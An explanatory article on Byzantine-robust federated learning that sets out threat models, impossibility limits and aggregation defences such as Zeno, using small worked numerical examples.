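# Byzantine clients in federated learning: the arbitrary-vector threat model, the share of attackers, and the limits of robustness guarantees

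## What is federated learning, and what is a Byzantine client?

Federated learning trains a machine-learning model on data that stays with its owners. A central server holds the model, and participants called clients, such as phones, hospitals or banks, hold the data. Each client uses its data to compute a proposed change to the model, called an update, and sends only that to the server. The server combines the updates, usually by averaging them, and the process repeats. A Byzantine client is one that may send anything in place of an honest update, either because someone has taken it over or because it has broken. The server cannot directly check updates against the data because it never sees the data. Since the late 2010s, researchers have studied how many Byzantine clients training can tolerate and how good the resulting model can still be.

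McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the term federated learning in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They wanted phones to help train language and image models without uploading what people type and photograph.

### One training round

A model in this setting is a long list of numbers, its parameters, which one can treat as a single vector $w$. The smallest network in the experiments of McMahan and colleagues has 199,210 parameters and the largest 4,950,544. A loss function measures how badly the model does on a set of examples, and training means lowering it. The gradient of the loss is a vector as long as $w$, and each of its entries gives the rate at which the loss rises when the matching parameter grows a little. A small step against the gradient therefore lowers the loss:

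$$w \leftarrow w - \eta g$$

Here $g$ is the gradient, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. If the gradient for some parameter is 1 and $\eta$ is 0.1, that parameter goes down by 0.1.

Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, a long survey by researchers from some two dozen institutions, break a typical round into five steps:

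1. The server picks some clients from those available. Phones might check in only when they are plugged in, idle and on unmetered wi-fi.
2. The chosen clients download the current parameters and a training program.
3. Each of them runs the program on its own data.
4. The server collects the results and combines them, and it may leave out stragglers once enough clients have reported.
5. The server changes the shared model accordingly.

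Step 4 is the one that matters for Byzantine clients, and the rule that McMahan and colleagues proposed for it is a weighted average. In the simplest version every client $k$ computes one gradient $g_k$ over all its data, and the server takes a single step:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \sum_k p_k g_k$$

The weight $p_k$ is the client's share of all the training examples, so the weights add up to 1. The clients could just as well take the step themselves and let the server average the models they end up with; the result is the same. And once the clients are taking the steps, nothing stops them from taking many before they report. That is federated averaging, or FedAvg. Each client starts from $w_t$, makes several passes over its data in small batches, and arrives at its own model $w_{t+1}^k$, and the server sets

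$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k p_k w_{t+1}^k.$$

A client can instead send the difference between its model and $w_t$. The server then adds the weighted average of the differences to $w_t$ and gets the same model. "Update" means either this difference or a plain gradient.

Clients do the extra local work to reduce communication. McMahan and colleagues expected phones to upload at 1 MB per second or less, which makes the number of rounds the main constraint. They trained a small image network on handwritten digits spread over 100 clients, with ten clients in each round. When the images were shuffled evenly over the clients, the single-gradient version needed 626 rounds to reach 99% accuracy, and FedAvg, with five local passes and batches of ten, needed 20. When most clients held only two of the ten digits, the two methods needed 483 and 229 rounds. Data that differ between clients in this way are called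 heterogeneous, and they are normal on phones because people type different things.

Averaging whole models does not always work. McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit-recognition networks that had started from different random parameters and got a bad model. When the two networks shared a starting point, the average did much better than either network. FedAvg restarts every client from the same $w_t$ in each round, which seems to be why it works as well as it does. *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024), a review that leans towards large industrial systems, still counts FedAvg and its variants among the most popular algorithms in use.

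### Phones and hospitals

Federated learning has two kinds of client. In cross-silo federated learning, the clients are organisations, such as hospitals or banks, that want a shared model but cannot pool their records. In cross-device federated learning, they are phones and other small devices. Avent and colleagues put the typical number of clients at 2 to 100 for cross-silo and up to 10 billion for cross-device. *Scalability and Performance Evaluation of Federated Learning Frameworks* (2026) gives a similar split of 2 to 100 organisations and potentially millions of devices. According to *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* (2025), the best-known production systems are cross-device. Google's and Apple's mobile keyboards are examples.

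An organisation usually takes part in every round. A phone will probably take part at most once, because the server draws only 50 to 5,000 devices per round from a population of a million or more, and at least 5% of those drawn can be expected to fail or drop out. One of ten hospitals has a tenth of the weight in the average every round, whereas one of 5,000 phones has a five-thousandth, probably only once. Avent and colleagues write that an adversary with a single client may be insignificant in the cross-device setting, where clients are devices such as phones, but could have enormous impact in the cross-silo setting, where they are organisations. This holds for a client whose updates stay within the usual range, but not for one that can send any vector, as the arithmetic of the average shows below.

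### Where the word "Byzantine" comes from

The term "Byzantine" comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982). In the paper's story, several divisions of the Byzantine army are camped around an enemy city, each under its own general. The generals must agree on a plan, but they can communicate only by messenger, and some of them may be traitors. Loyal generals follow the agreed procedure, while traitors "may do anything they wish". With unsigned messages, the loyal generals are guaranteed to agree only if they make up more than two-thirds of all the generals. Three generals cannot cope with even one traitor, because a lieutenant who gets the order "attack" from the commander and hears from the other lieutenant that the order was "retreat" cannot tell which of them is lying.

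*Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980), by the same three researchers, had already presented the problem without the name. In a note on *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Lamport explains that he wanted a story for it because he thought the dining philosophers problem had received so much attention for having one. He first made the generals Albanian, thinking that no Albanian was likely to object because Albania was then a closed country, but changed them to Byzantine after a colleague pointed out that Albanians also lived elsewhere.

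"The Byzantine Generals Problem" uses traitorous generals to stand for faulty computers, and "loyal" simply means nonfaulty. Engineers who need a very reliable machine run several processors side by side and take a majority vote, but the vote can go wrong if a faulty part gives different values to different processors. For instance, a failing input unit might put a marginal signal on a wire, which some processors read as 0 and others as 1. The paper's practical discussion treats random malfunction and "malicious intelligence" as two cases of one model, which differ only in how hard it must be to forge a signature. One model covers both because the guarantee has to hold whatever the faulty party does, so the proof doesn't depend on the party's reasons.

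Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, applied the idea to training with a server and many workers, and they also included unintentional failures. Their examples of Byzantine failure are stalled processes and biases in how the data are distributed across the machines. If a worker sends nothing, their server treats this as a vector of zeros. Avent and colleagues add faults specific to federated learning, such as a bug that inverts the pixels of every image on a device. The server cannot find this bug by inspecting the images, because it has no access to them. They expect unintentional failures to do less damage than attacks, but think they may be more common. The server often cannot tell the two apart, because a bug that multiplies an update by −1,000 produces the same vector as an attacker who does so on purpose.

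The two-thirds condition from the Byzantine generals problem does not carry over to federated learning. It arises because a traitor can tell different generals different things. In federated learning, each client sends its update only to the server, which Blanchard and colleagues assume is reliable.

### Wrecking the model, planting a backdoor, spying

Attackers in federated learning pursue three aims that call for different defences, and the Byzantine literature is mostly about one of them.

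An untargeted attack is an attempt to lower the model's accuracy across the board or to keep training from converging. Avent and colleagues describe Byzantine attacks as the worst case of this kind, since the attacker can make its clients produce any output. The robustness guarantees concern this kind of attacker.

A backdoor attack tries to plant a hidden behaviour in a model while leaving its other behaviour unchanged. Avent and colleagues give the example of an attacker who gets an image classifier to label green cars as birds while it still classifies other pictures correctly. Someone who checks only overall accuracy will not notice the attack. They cite an experiment in which attackers who controlled 10% of the participating devices planted a backdoor even though the server ran anomaly detectors, and they report that defences against untargeted attacks often fail against backdoors. Some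 attacks fall between the two types, such as one that spoils the model for everyone except a small favoured group.

The remaining aim is to learn private data. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026), a survey, lists attacks that reveal whether a given record was in the training set, what general properties a participant's data have, or which labels they carry. Some of these attackers only observe the updates, while others tamper with the model to make it leak more. Observing is sometimes enough, since McMahan and colleagues point out that, for a model that takes in text as word counts, the non-zero entries of a client's gradient show exactly which words the user typed. No method of combining updates, however robust, can stop an attacker who only observes and sends honest updates.

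### One vector is enough to defeat an average

Suppose ten clients train a model with a single parameter, and the server averages their gradients. Nine honest clients compute a gradient of 1. The tenth wants the mean to be −5, so it sends the number $x$ that satisfies $(9 + x)/10 = -5$, which is $x = -59$. With a learning rate of 0.1, the server raises the parameter by 0.5 when it should have lowered it by 0.1.

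If the attacker had kept to the range of the honest clients and sent −1, the mean would have been 0.8 and training would have gone on a little more slowly. The attacker can do so much damage because nothing limits the size of what it sends. For the same reason, having many clients does not help by itself. Among 5,000 phones, one attacker gets the same mean of −5 by sending −29,999. With several attackers, each can send a smaller value. If 4 clients out of 20 are Byzantine and the other 16 send 1, each attacker only has to send −29 to get that mean.

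Blanchard and colleagues prove the general statement in two lines. Suppose that the server combines the vectors $V_1, \dots, V_n$ from $n$ clients by any fixed linear rule,

$$F = \lambda_1 V_1 + \dots + \lambda_n V_n,$$

where none of the weights $\lambda_i$ is zero. Let $U$ be any vector the attacker would like the server to end up with. If client $n$ is the attacker, it sends

$$V_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n} U - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_n} V_i.$$

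When the server multiplies this vector by $\lambda_n$ and adds the rest, the honest vectors cancel and $F = U$. The plain mean sets every weight to $1/n$, and with $n = 10$ and $U = -5$ the formula again gives −59. FedAvg sets $\lambda_k = p_k$, so an attacker with less weight only has to send larger values. If the honest clients all send 1, an attacker with 1% of the data has to send −599 to get the same $U$. In a real network, the attacker repeats this calculation for each parameter.

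To make the aggregate exactly $U$, the attacker must know the weights and what everyone else sent. Blanchard and colleagues grant it that knowledge, one of several powers that a formal definition has to specify. But the attacker can do harm with much less. If the tenth client had guessed that the nine honest numbers add up to 8 when they really add up to 9, it would have sent −58 and got a mean of −4.9. An attacker who knows nothing about the others and only wants to ruin the model can send an enormous vector in any direction.

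The lemma also applies to attacks with aims other than ruining the shared model. If clients send whole models, one client can replace the shared model in a single round with a model $U$ that the attacker prepared beforehand, possibly containing a backdoor.

A linear rule can withstand an attacker only by giving it a weight of zero, and as Blanchard and colleagues remark, the server would then have to know which client is the attacker. A server that picks its weights after looking at the vectors is no longer using a linear rule, and the rules that replace the average all depend on the vectors in a similar way. Immunity to attackers is not enough to make a rule useful, and *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) gives the example of a server that always outputs zero, which no attacker can influence but which learns nothing.

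Defending against Byzantine clients can make it harder to preserve clients' privacy. Many systems protect clients from a curious server with secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server learn the sum of the updates but not the individual ones, so it cannot inspect any one client's vector. A sum is a linear rule, and Avent and colleagues note that many Byzantine-robust methods need non-linear operations, which the protocol was not designed for. They mention two partial remedies, neither settled when they wrote. One approximates a geometric median, a kind of average that resists outliers, by running the protocol several times per round. The other has each client prove cryptographically that its update is no larger than some limit, which would stop the −59 without revealing what the client sent.

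## How is the attacker defined formally?

A formal definition of the attacker is largely a list of its powers, including knowledge of every other client's update. A proof of robustness holds only against attackers with no powers beyond those listed.

### Training with an arbitrary vector

Suppose $n$ clients train a model with $d$ parameters and $f$ of them are Byzantine. Call the set of honest clients $\mathcal{H}$; it has $n-f$ members. The server does not know who belongs to it, though most work assumes that the server knows $f$ or an upper bound on it. Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, start from FedAvg and change two things. Each Byzantine client sends any vector of $d$ numbers as its update $u_i$, and the server puts the updates through an aggregation rule $A$ instead of averaging them. If every client takes part, the new parameters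 are

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \gamma A(u_1, \dots, u_n),$$

where $\gamma$ is the server's step size. If $A$ is the mean, $\gamma$ is 1 and nobody attacks, this is FedAvg with equal weights. Li, Ngai and Voigt (2023), in *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning*, compress the attacker into a single symbol:

$$u_i = \begin{cases} \star & \text{if client } i \text{ is Byzantine,} \\ w_{t+1}^i - w_t & \text{if client } i \text{ is honest,} \end{cases}$$

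where $w_{t+1}^i$ is the model that client $i$ reaches on its own data and $\star$ stands for any value at all. That includes the honest update, so a Byzantine client can behave well for a hundred rounds and then strike. The value can also depend on the other vectors. When Blanchard and colleagues define resilience for a single round, the Byzantine vectors can stand in any $f$ places in the list and can be any random vectors, "possibly dependent" on the honest ones. In effect the server commits itself to a rule, the honest clients compute, and the attackers move last. If 4 clients out of 20 are attackers, there are 4,845 possible groups of attackers, and a guarantee has to hold for each group and for any four vectors that it sends.

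An attacker can also lie about anything else the server collects. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues, 2025), clients report their current loss along with their gradient, so a Byzantine client may send an arbitrary loss too.

### The honest loss and (f, ε)-resilience

Without attackers, the server looks for the parameters that minimise the average loss over all clients. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, call this goal vacuous once some clients are Byzantine. An attacker can claim to have any loss function, and that function counts towards the average. Suppose the model has one parameter $w$ and client $i$ has the loss $\frac{1}{2}(w - a_i)^2$, where $a_i$ is the value that fits its data best. The average loss is then lowest at the mean of the $a_i$. If 16 honest clients have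 $a_i = 1$ and 4 attackers claim to have $a_i = -29$, the minimum is at −5, and an algorithm that solved the all-clients problem perfectly would return the model the attackers wanted.

The usual target is therefore the honest loss, the average over the honest clients only:

$$L_{\mathcal{H}}(w) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|} \sum_{i \in \mathcal{H}} L_i(w).$$

An algorithm is $(f, \varepsilon)$-resilient if, despite $f$ Byzantine clients, it outputs parameters $\hat{w}$ with

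$$L_{\mathcal{H}}(\hat{w}) - \min_w L_{\mathcal{H}}(w) \le \varepsilon.$$

In the example, the honest loss has its minimum of 0 at $w = 1$. An output of 1.2 gives a loss of 0.02, and an output of −5 gives a loss of 18. The server cannot compute $L_{\mathcal{H}}$ because it does not know which clients are honest. Only someone who knows which clients are attackers can compute it, such as an experimenter who planted them.

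Liu, Gupta and Vaidya (2021), in *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization*, introduced the term $(f, \varepsilon)$-resilience, with $\varepsilon$ bounding the distance between $\hat{w}$ and the nearest minimiser. They object to measuring by loss because the result depends on the scale of the loss functions. If every loss in the example is multiplied by 100, the best parameter is still 1 and an output of 1.2 is still 0.2 away from it, but the excess loss rises from 0.02 to 2. Neither measure is practical for neural networks, because nobody can guarantee finding the minimum of such a loss. Allouah and colleagues, in the 2024 paper, instead require the expected squared length of the honest loss's gradient at $\hat{w}$ to be at most $\varepsilon$. This is a weaker guarantee, because the gradient can also vanish at points that are not minima. It also depends on scale,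 since the same multiplication raises the squared gradient at 1.2 from 0.04 to 400. Values of $\varepsilon$ from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers use the same measure and the same scale.

Liu and colleagues also cover the case where there are fewer attackers than expected. If the server prepares for 4 attackers and only 2 clients misbehave, it generally cannot tell that there are only 2, because two other clients might be attackers who are behaving normally. Their definition therefore requires the output to be close to a minimiser for every group of $n - f$ honest clients, here every group of 16 out of the 18 honest ones.

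Liu and colleagues recount that an exact answer ($\varepsilon = 0$) is possible only if the combined loss functions of any 12 of the 20 clients have the same minimisers as those of any 16 clients that include them. The condition concerns groups of 12 because 4 of any 16 clients the server trusts may be attackers, leaving as few as 12 honest ones. Clients with identical data distributions satisfy it, but they are rare in practice. When the minimisers can lie up to $\varepsilon$ apart, Liu and colleagues prove that no deterministic algorithm can guarantee a distance less than $\varepsilon$, and that some algorithm achieves $2\varepsilon$.

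### What the attackers know, and whether they cooperate

Blanchard and colleagues assume that the Byzantine clients have full knowledge of the system, including the aggregation rule and every other client's vector, and that they can collaborate. This omniscient attacker is still standard. *PRODIGY* (Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar, 2025) uses the same assumptions and calls them the strongest adversarial model.

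An attacker that cannot see the honest vectors has to estimate them, for instance from the data on the devices it controls. If it does not know the aggregation rule, it has to find a vector that does damage under many rules, which will usually do less damage under any one rule than a vector designed for that rule.

Colluding attackers can beat some rules that a lone attacker can't. Blanchard and colleagues consider a server that picks, from the vectors it received, the one with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. A single attacker gains little by sending a distant vector, since the server won't pick it. But if 16 honest clients send 1, three attackers send −37 and a fourth sends −5, the mean of all 20 numbers is −5. The number closest to the mean always has the smallest sum of squared distances, so the server picks −5, whose sum is 3,648, over an honest 1, whose sum is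 4,368. The first three attackers move the mean to the value the fourth sends. The fourth has to know what the others send, so the definition has to include whether attackers can communicate.

### Changing attackers and missing rounds

Most proofs assume that the same $f$ clients are Byzantine throughout training. In *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning*, Dorfman, Yehya and Levy (2024) point out that faults can be intermittent, attacks may be temporary, and a software update can create or fix a vulnerability. If a different 4 of 20 clients attack in each round, every client may have attacked after five rounds, leaving no fixed group of honest clients whose loss could be minimised. Dorfman and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that all clients draw their data from one distribution, so the target is the same whichever clients are honest.

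Defences that rely on past gradients also work less well when the set of attackers changes between rounds. A method that uses only the current round may fail to converge, because attackers can hide a small push within the ordinary noise of the gradients in every round. The leading remedy is momentum, in which each client sends a running average of its gradients so that the noise partly cancels. In a run of 10,000 rounds, the newest gradient would get a weight of around 1%. When a client recovers from a fault, its running average still contains the faulty gradients, and after 100 more rounds a faulty gradient keeps about 37% of its original weight.

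Dorfman and colleagues cite an earlier proof that convergence is impossible if the attackers change in every round. Their method, DynaBRO, looks back over far fewer rounds than momentum does, on average about the logarithm of the total. If the attackers change in no more than about $\sqrt{T}$ of $T$ rounds (on the order of 100 in 10,000), its convergence rate nearly matches the best known rate for fixed attackers, and it gets steadily worse with more changes. The proof assumes a fixed limit on the noise in every gradient, which is stronger than the usual assumption of a limit on its variance. A server that draws a random subset of clients in each round also changes who is attacking, and it may draw mostly attackers by chance. Li and colleagues ruled this out by having every client take part in every round of their experiments.

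The threat model must also specify timing. In synchronous rounds, the server can wait for a fixed time and then count a missing vector as zero, which makes silence a weak attack. If 4 clients out of 20 stay silent and the others send 1, the average falls to 0.8. Without rounds, the server updates the model whenever a vector arrives, so it has no batch of vectors to compare. *Zeno++* (2019) calls a bound on the number of Byzantine clients "meaningless" in this setting, because attackers' vectors may arrive one after another even when most clients are honest. *Weight for Robustness* (2025) instead requires that attackers send less than half of the updates. This is stricter than requiring most clients to be honest, because attackers can send updates faster. If 4 attackers among 20 clients answer four times as fast as the rest, they send 16 updates for every 16 honest ones, which already violates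 the condition.

### An honest server that reads every vector

These models assume an honest server. Blanchard and colleagues remark that the server could be replicated by classical techniques so that it is not a single point of failure. *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (2019) works out a version with several servers, some of which may be Byzantine, and illustrates it with 4 servers, one of them Byzantine, and 7 clients, 3 of them Byzantine. Liu and colleagues note that clients who are all connected to each other can imitate a server if fewer than a third of them are Byzantine. With 20 clients, that allows at most 6 attackers, whereas 9 would still be a minority with an honest server. This is the threshold from the Byzantine generals problem, and it applies here because a client can again send different messages to different recipients.

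A dishonest server can try to uncover individual updates or tamper with the result. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Averaging with Byzantine Aggregators in Asynchronous Networks* (2026) calls parties that do the first "privacy-Byzantine" and those that do the second "integrity-Byzantine". Secure aggregation protects clients against privacy-Byzantine parties. In the classic protocol, each pair of clients agrees on a random vector, called a mask, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. If both updates are 1 and the mask is 713, one client sends 714 and the other sends −712. The server can't recover an update from either number alone, but the two add up to 2, and when all clients are included, every mask cancels.

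Secure aggregation conflicts with the assumption that the server sees each client's vector. Suppose 16 honest clients send 1 and 4 attackers send −29. Under secure aggregation, the server learns only the sum, −100. Twenty honest clients who each sent −5 would produce the same sum, so the server cannot detect the attack from it. Computing a median requires the individual values, and a distance-based rule requires the distances between them, but secure aggregation hides both. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) concludes that most protocols in use can protect either the server from Byzantine clients or the clients from a curious server, but not both.

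One compromise is to hide updates within small groups. *Secure Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning via Clustering* (2021) has the server run secure averaging inside each randomly formed group and then apply a robust rule to the group averages. This can raise the attacker share, because a single attacker can set its group's average to any value, so the whole group counts as Byzantine. If 20 clients form 10 pairs, 4 attackers can spoil 4 of the 10, or 40%. In 5 groups of four, they can spoil 80%. Larger groups hide individual updates better but tolerate fewer attackers. *zPROBE* (2022) adds that regrouping the clients also leaks information, because the server then sees the same clients in different combinations.

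Another approach uses two servers. In *Secure Byzantine-Robust Machine Learning* (2020), each client splits its vector into two parts that add up to it and sends one part to each server. The servers then carry out a distance-based rule together. Clients no longer need to trust a single server with their updates, but they must trust the two servers not to pool what they hold. Some schemes also reveal more than the final result. According to *zPROBE*, the earlier scheme BREA shows the server all pairwise distances between updates, and a single client working with the server could expose every client's update.

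### One vote per client

An attacker share of 4 in 20 is meaningful only if the attackers cannot add clients. If the 4 attackers register 12 fake clients, they control 16 of 32. Ergisi and colleagues distinguish Byzantine attacks from such Sybil attacks, in which an adversary joins and leaves at will and poses as many clients. The usual defences against the two conflict, because Byzantine-robust rules tend to treat similar updates as a sign of honesty, while Sybil defences treat very similar updates as a sign that one person controls the clients sending them. The threat model therefore needs a check that each client is real, and the robustness theorems assume this check is in place.

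In FedAvg, a client's weight depends on how many examples it has, and the server usually has to rely on the client to report that number truthfully. Li and colleagues assume, as most work on Byzantine robustness does, that all clients hold the same number of examples, so every client gets equal weight.

### Why assume the worst, and what speaks against it

A defender can't choose which attack it will face. Several robust rules were proved to converge under particular conditions, and later attacks defeated them by exploiting cases where those conditions failed. Li and colleagues list examples, including attacks that stay within the natural spread of the honest updates. A theorem that allows any vector also covers attacks not yet invented, as long as its other assumptions hold. A guarantee against an omniscient, colluding attacker also holds against an ignorant one acting alone.

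The objection is that such attackers may hardly exist. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) cites earlier findings that a successful attack typically needs about 20% of the clients. In a system with a million phones, that is 200,000 devices. To collude, they would have to exchange messages every round, probably through a central command server, which firewalls can detect and whose loss would end the attack. Among hospitals or companies, the attacker would have to break into several well-guarded networks. The objection has some force, but it concerns how likely the attack is and does not weaken the guarantee itself. Overestimating the number of attackers can reduce accuracy, because a server that discards the four most suspicious updates in each round discards four honest ones when nobody is attacking.

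For someone who proposes an attack, the burden runs the other way. A defence is more convincing the stronger the attackers it withstands, and an attack is more convincing the less its attackers need to know. Two recent papers weaken the attacker in different respects. (Others restrict it to altering its training data, so that it can no longer send any vector it likes.)

In *Understanding Byzantine Robustness in Federated Learning with A Black-box Server*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2024) assume that attackers can collude but don't know the aggregation rule, which the server draws at random each round from a secret set. Suppose there are two rules and two attacks. Attack A does 10 units of damage to rule 1 and 2 units to rule 2, and attack B does 4 and 6. If the server always uses rule 1 and the attackers know it, they choose A and do 10 units of damage. If the server tosses a coin each round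 and the attackers know both rules, they still choose A, which does 6 units on average against B's 5. If they know nothing and pick an attack at random, the average is 5.5. Zhao and colleagues describe the benefit of secrecy as a reduction from a maximum to an expectation, as in the step from 6 to 5.5 here. Most of the reduction in damage in this invented example comes from the coin toss, which needs no secrecy. The general inequality guarantees only that an average cannot exceed the maximum, so attackers who happen to guess the best attack lose nothing. Zhao and colleagues also concede that attackers may identify a fixed rule by trying one attack after another.

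Mouri and colleagues go further. Their attackers do not know the rule, do not see any other client's update and do not communicate. Formally, let $\mathcal{P}_i$ be what attacker $i$ knows before a round, such as its code, its own data and the earlier shared models, and let $\mathcal{K}_i$ be everything it knows when it chooses its vector. The attackers are non-collusive if, for any two of them, what they have learned in the meantime has nothing in common:

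$$(\mathcal{K}_i - \mathcal{P}_i) \cap (\mathcal{K}_j - \mathcal{P}_j) = \emptyset \quad \text{for all } i \neq j.$$

The non-collusion assumption is based on malware that infects many phones and then works on each one separately. Under the formula, the phones cannot communicate during the attack, but they can follow identical instructions written beforehand, and in the malware scenario they all pursue the same goal. Non-collusion only removes the need to coordinate the phones during the attack. The attacker still has to infect them, and Mouri and colleagues assume by default that 20% of the clients are malicious.

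An isolated attacker can still learn about honest updates, because the server sends it the new model in every round. The XFED attack uses the distance between successive models to estimate how far apart honest updates typically lie, and so how large a deviation would go unnoticed. In experiments, it did substantial damage under most of the defences tested. The main exception, a defence in which the server has a small trusted dataset of its own, held up much better. For the defences it damaged, hiding the aggregation rule and preventing attackers from communicating would not have been enough to stop the attack.

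The table compares the attackers in these works. "Not restricted" means that the threat model allows any vector and does not limit what the attacker knows when choosing it.

| Work | Knows the rule | Knows honest updates | Collusion | Particular assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blanchard and colleagues | yes | yes | yes | synchronous rounds; a missing vector counts as zero |
| Ergisi and colleagues | yes | yes | yes | server has no clean data of its own |
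| Parsa and colleagues | yes | yes | yes | attackers may also report a false loss |
| Dorfman and colleagues | not restricted | not restricted | not restricted | attackers may change between rounds |
| *Weight for Robustness* | not restricted | not restricted | yes | no rounds; attackers send under half of all updates |
| Zhao and colleagues | no | depends on the attack | yes | server draws its rule from a secret set |
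| Mouri and colleagues | no | no | no | attackers see only their own device and the shared models |

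## Why does every guarantee fail at half, and what can be done beyond it?

No aggregation rule can guarantee anything once half of the clients are attackers, because the server can no longer tell which half is honest. Methods that work beyond that point either give the server extra information or let it return more than one model.

### Five clients against five

Suppose ten clients train a model with one parameter $w$, and client $i$ has the loss $\frac{1}{2}(w - a_i)^2$. From the first round to the last, clients 1 to 5 act as if their $a_i$ were 1, and clients 6 to 10 act as if theirs were −29. The server even knows that exactly five clients are attackers. Two situations fit everything it receives:

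- Clients 1 to 5 are honest, and the honest loss has its minimum at 1.
- Clients 6 to 10 are honest, and the honest loss has its minimum at −29.

The server gets the same vectors in both situations, so a fixed procedure returns the same $\hat{w}$ in both. Since the minima are 30 apart, $\hat{w}$ is at least 15 away from the correct minimum in one of them. If the server returns −14, halfway between, its excess loss is 112.5 in both situations. If it returns 1, its excess loss is either 0 or 450, depending on which clients are honest.

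The two answers can be arbitrarily far apart. If the distance between them is $D$, the worst-case error is at least $D/2$, so attackers can break any claimed guarantee $\varepsilon$ by choosing $D$ greater than $2\varepsilon$. Randomizing the server's output does not help, because the distances from any output to the two answers add up to at least $D$. Their expected values therefore do too, and at least one of them is $D/2$ or more. More rounds don't help either, because the attackers compute every update as prescribed, but on invented data. They do not need to know the aggregation rule or see an honest vector, and the limit holds even for attackers who can only alter their training data.

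Liu and colleagues proved the limit for distributed optimisation using an example with two clients, one of them an attacker. The attacker copies the honest client's loss function and shifts it sideways by slightly more than $2\varepsilon$, so both functions look equally plausible. No output can then be within $\varepsilon$ of both minima. Their lemma covers deterministic algorithms and any attacker share of one half or more. If six of ten clients are attackers, four of them can imitate the four honest clients but with a different minimum, while the other two send anything. Allouah and colleagues prove in *Robust Distributed Learning* that the limit is lower when honest clients' data differ in certain ways.

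The argument fails when fewer than half the clients are attackers, because any two groups that might be the honest one must overlap. With 20 clients and 4 attackers, any two groups of 16 share at least 12 clients. With 9 attackers, any two groups of 11 share at least 2, but with 10 attackers, two groups of 10 can have no clients in common. Suppose every honest client sends 1 and every attacker sends −29. With 9 attackers, the median of the 20 numbers is 1, but with 10, no rule can tell from the numbers which value is the honest one.

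The algorithm behind Liu and colleagues' guarantee of $2\varepsilon$ relies on the overlap. Clients send the server their whole loss functions. With 20 clients, the server finds the minimiser for each group of 16 and measures its distance from the minimiser of every subgroup of 12. It then picks the group whose largest distance is smallest. That group shares at least 12 clients with any group of 16 honest ones, which limits how far apart the two groups' minimisers can be. The server has to make about 8.8 million comparisons, and Liu and colleagues say the algorithm is not very practical, but it serves to prove that the guarantee is possible.

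### One half with a server, one third without

In the Byzantine generals problem, more than two-thirds of the generals must be loyal, but a federated learning server can in principle work with any honest majority, because an attacker cannot send different false messages to different clients.

Without a server, a minority of attackers can leave honest clients with different models, even if the honest clients all follow the same rule. Suppose seven clients send their values to each other, and each honest client takes the median of all seven, including its own. Two honest clients have the value 0 and two have 10. The other three clients are attackers, who send 0 to the first pair and 10 to the second. The first pair then has five zeros and two tens and computes a median of 0, while the second pair computes 10.

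To avoid this, the clients can first use Byzantine broadcast, a procedure for relaying messages until all honest clients have the same list of vectors. Each can then run the server's computation itself. Liu and colleagues assume fewer than a third of the clients are Byzantine for this step. The limit comes from the Byzantine generals problem, in which three generals exchanging unsigned messages cannot be sure of reaching agreement if one is a traitor. If a third or more of the clients are attackers, one can divide all clients into three groups with every attacker in the same group. A procedure that worked for these clients would also work for three generals, each simulating one group, which is impossible with unsigned messages.

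The one-third limit also applies to an honest server if messages can take arbitrarily long. In the synchronous rounds that Liu and colleagues assume, a client that sends nothing must be faulty, so the server can drop it, going from 20 clients with at most 4 attackers to 19 with at most 3. Without a deadline, the server can't tell a faulty client from a slow one. If up to 7 of 20 clients may be attackers, the server can't wait for more than 13 vectors, because the attackers may never send theirs. But the 7 missing vectors may belong to slow honest clients, and then the 13 that arrived come from 7 attackers and 6 honest clients. With up to 6 attackers, the server can wait for 14 vectors, of which at least 8 are honest. In general, the server can count on $n - 2f$ honest vectors against $f$ from attackers, so it needs $f < n/3$ for an honest majority.

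*Impact of Redundancy on Resilience in Distributed Optimization and Learning* (2022) covers Byzantine clients and asynchronous operation together. Its condition compares the minimiser of $n - f$ clients with that of groups as small as $n - r - 2f$, whereas Liu and colleagues used groups as small as $n - 2f$. If $r$ is the number of clients whose vectors the server does not wait for, and $r = f$, the smallest group has $n - 3f$ members, which is zero when a third of the clients are attackers. This does not contradict the condition in *Weight for Robustness* that attackers send less than half of all updates, because that condition is an assumption about which updates arrive. It may fail when honest clients are slow.

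### A small dataset the server can trust

In the example with ten clients, a single honest data point in the server's hands would settle which camp to believe. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, the forerunner of *Zeno++*, use this idea to score updates. When the gradients have arrived, the server draws a few training examples of its own and calculates how much each gradient $u$ would lower the loss $\hat{L}$ on them:

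$$\text{score}(u) = \hat{L}(w) - \hat{L}(w - \eta u) - \rho \|u\|^2.$$

The last term, with a small constant $\rho$, penalises large gradients. The server discards the $b$ gradients with the lowest scores and averages the rest. Suppose the server's own data give the loss $\frac{1}{2}(w-1)^2$, the model is at $w = 0$, and the learning rate $\eta$ is 0.1. The first camp sends a gradient of −1, which would lower the loss from 0.5 to 0.405. The second camp sends 29, which would raise it to 7.605. With $\rho = 0.0005$, the value in the paper's experiments, the scores are about 0.09 and −7.5. The attackers cannot tailor their gradients to the server's examples, because the server draws those examples after it receives the gradients.

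Xie and colleagues prove convergence with only one honest client, if the server discards at least as many gradients as there are attackers and its loss estimate is unbiased. In theory, one example per round is enough, and in their experiments they used four. Discarding too many gradients is expensive, however. Their bound on the error contains the factor

$$\frac{(b - f + 1)(n - f)}{(n - b)^2}.$$

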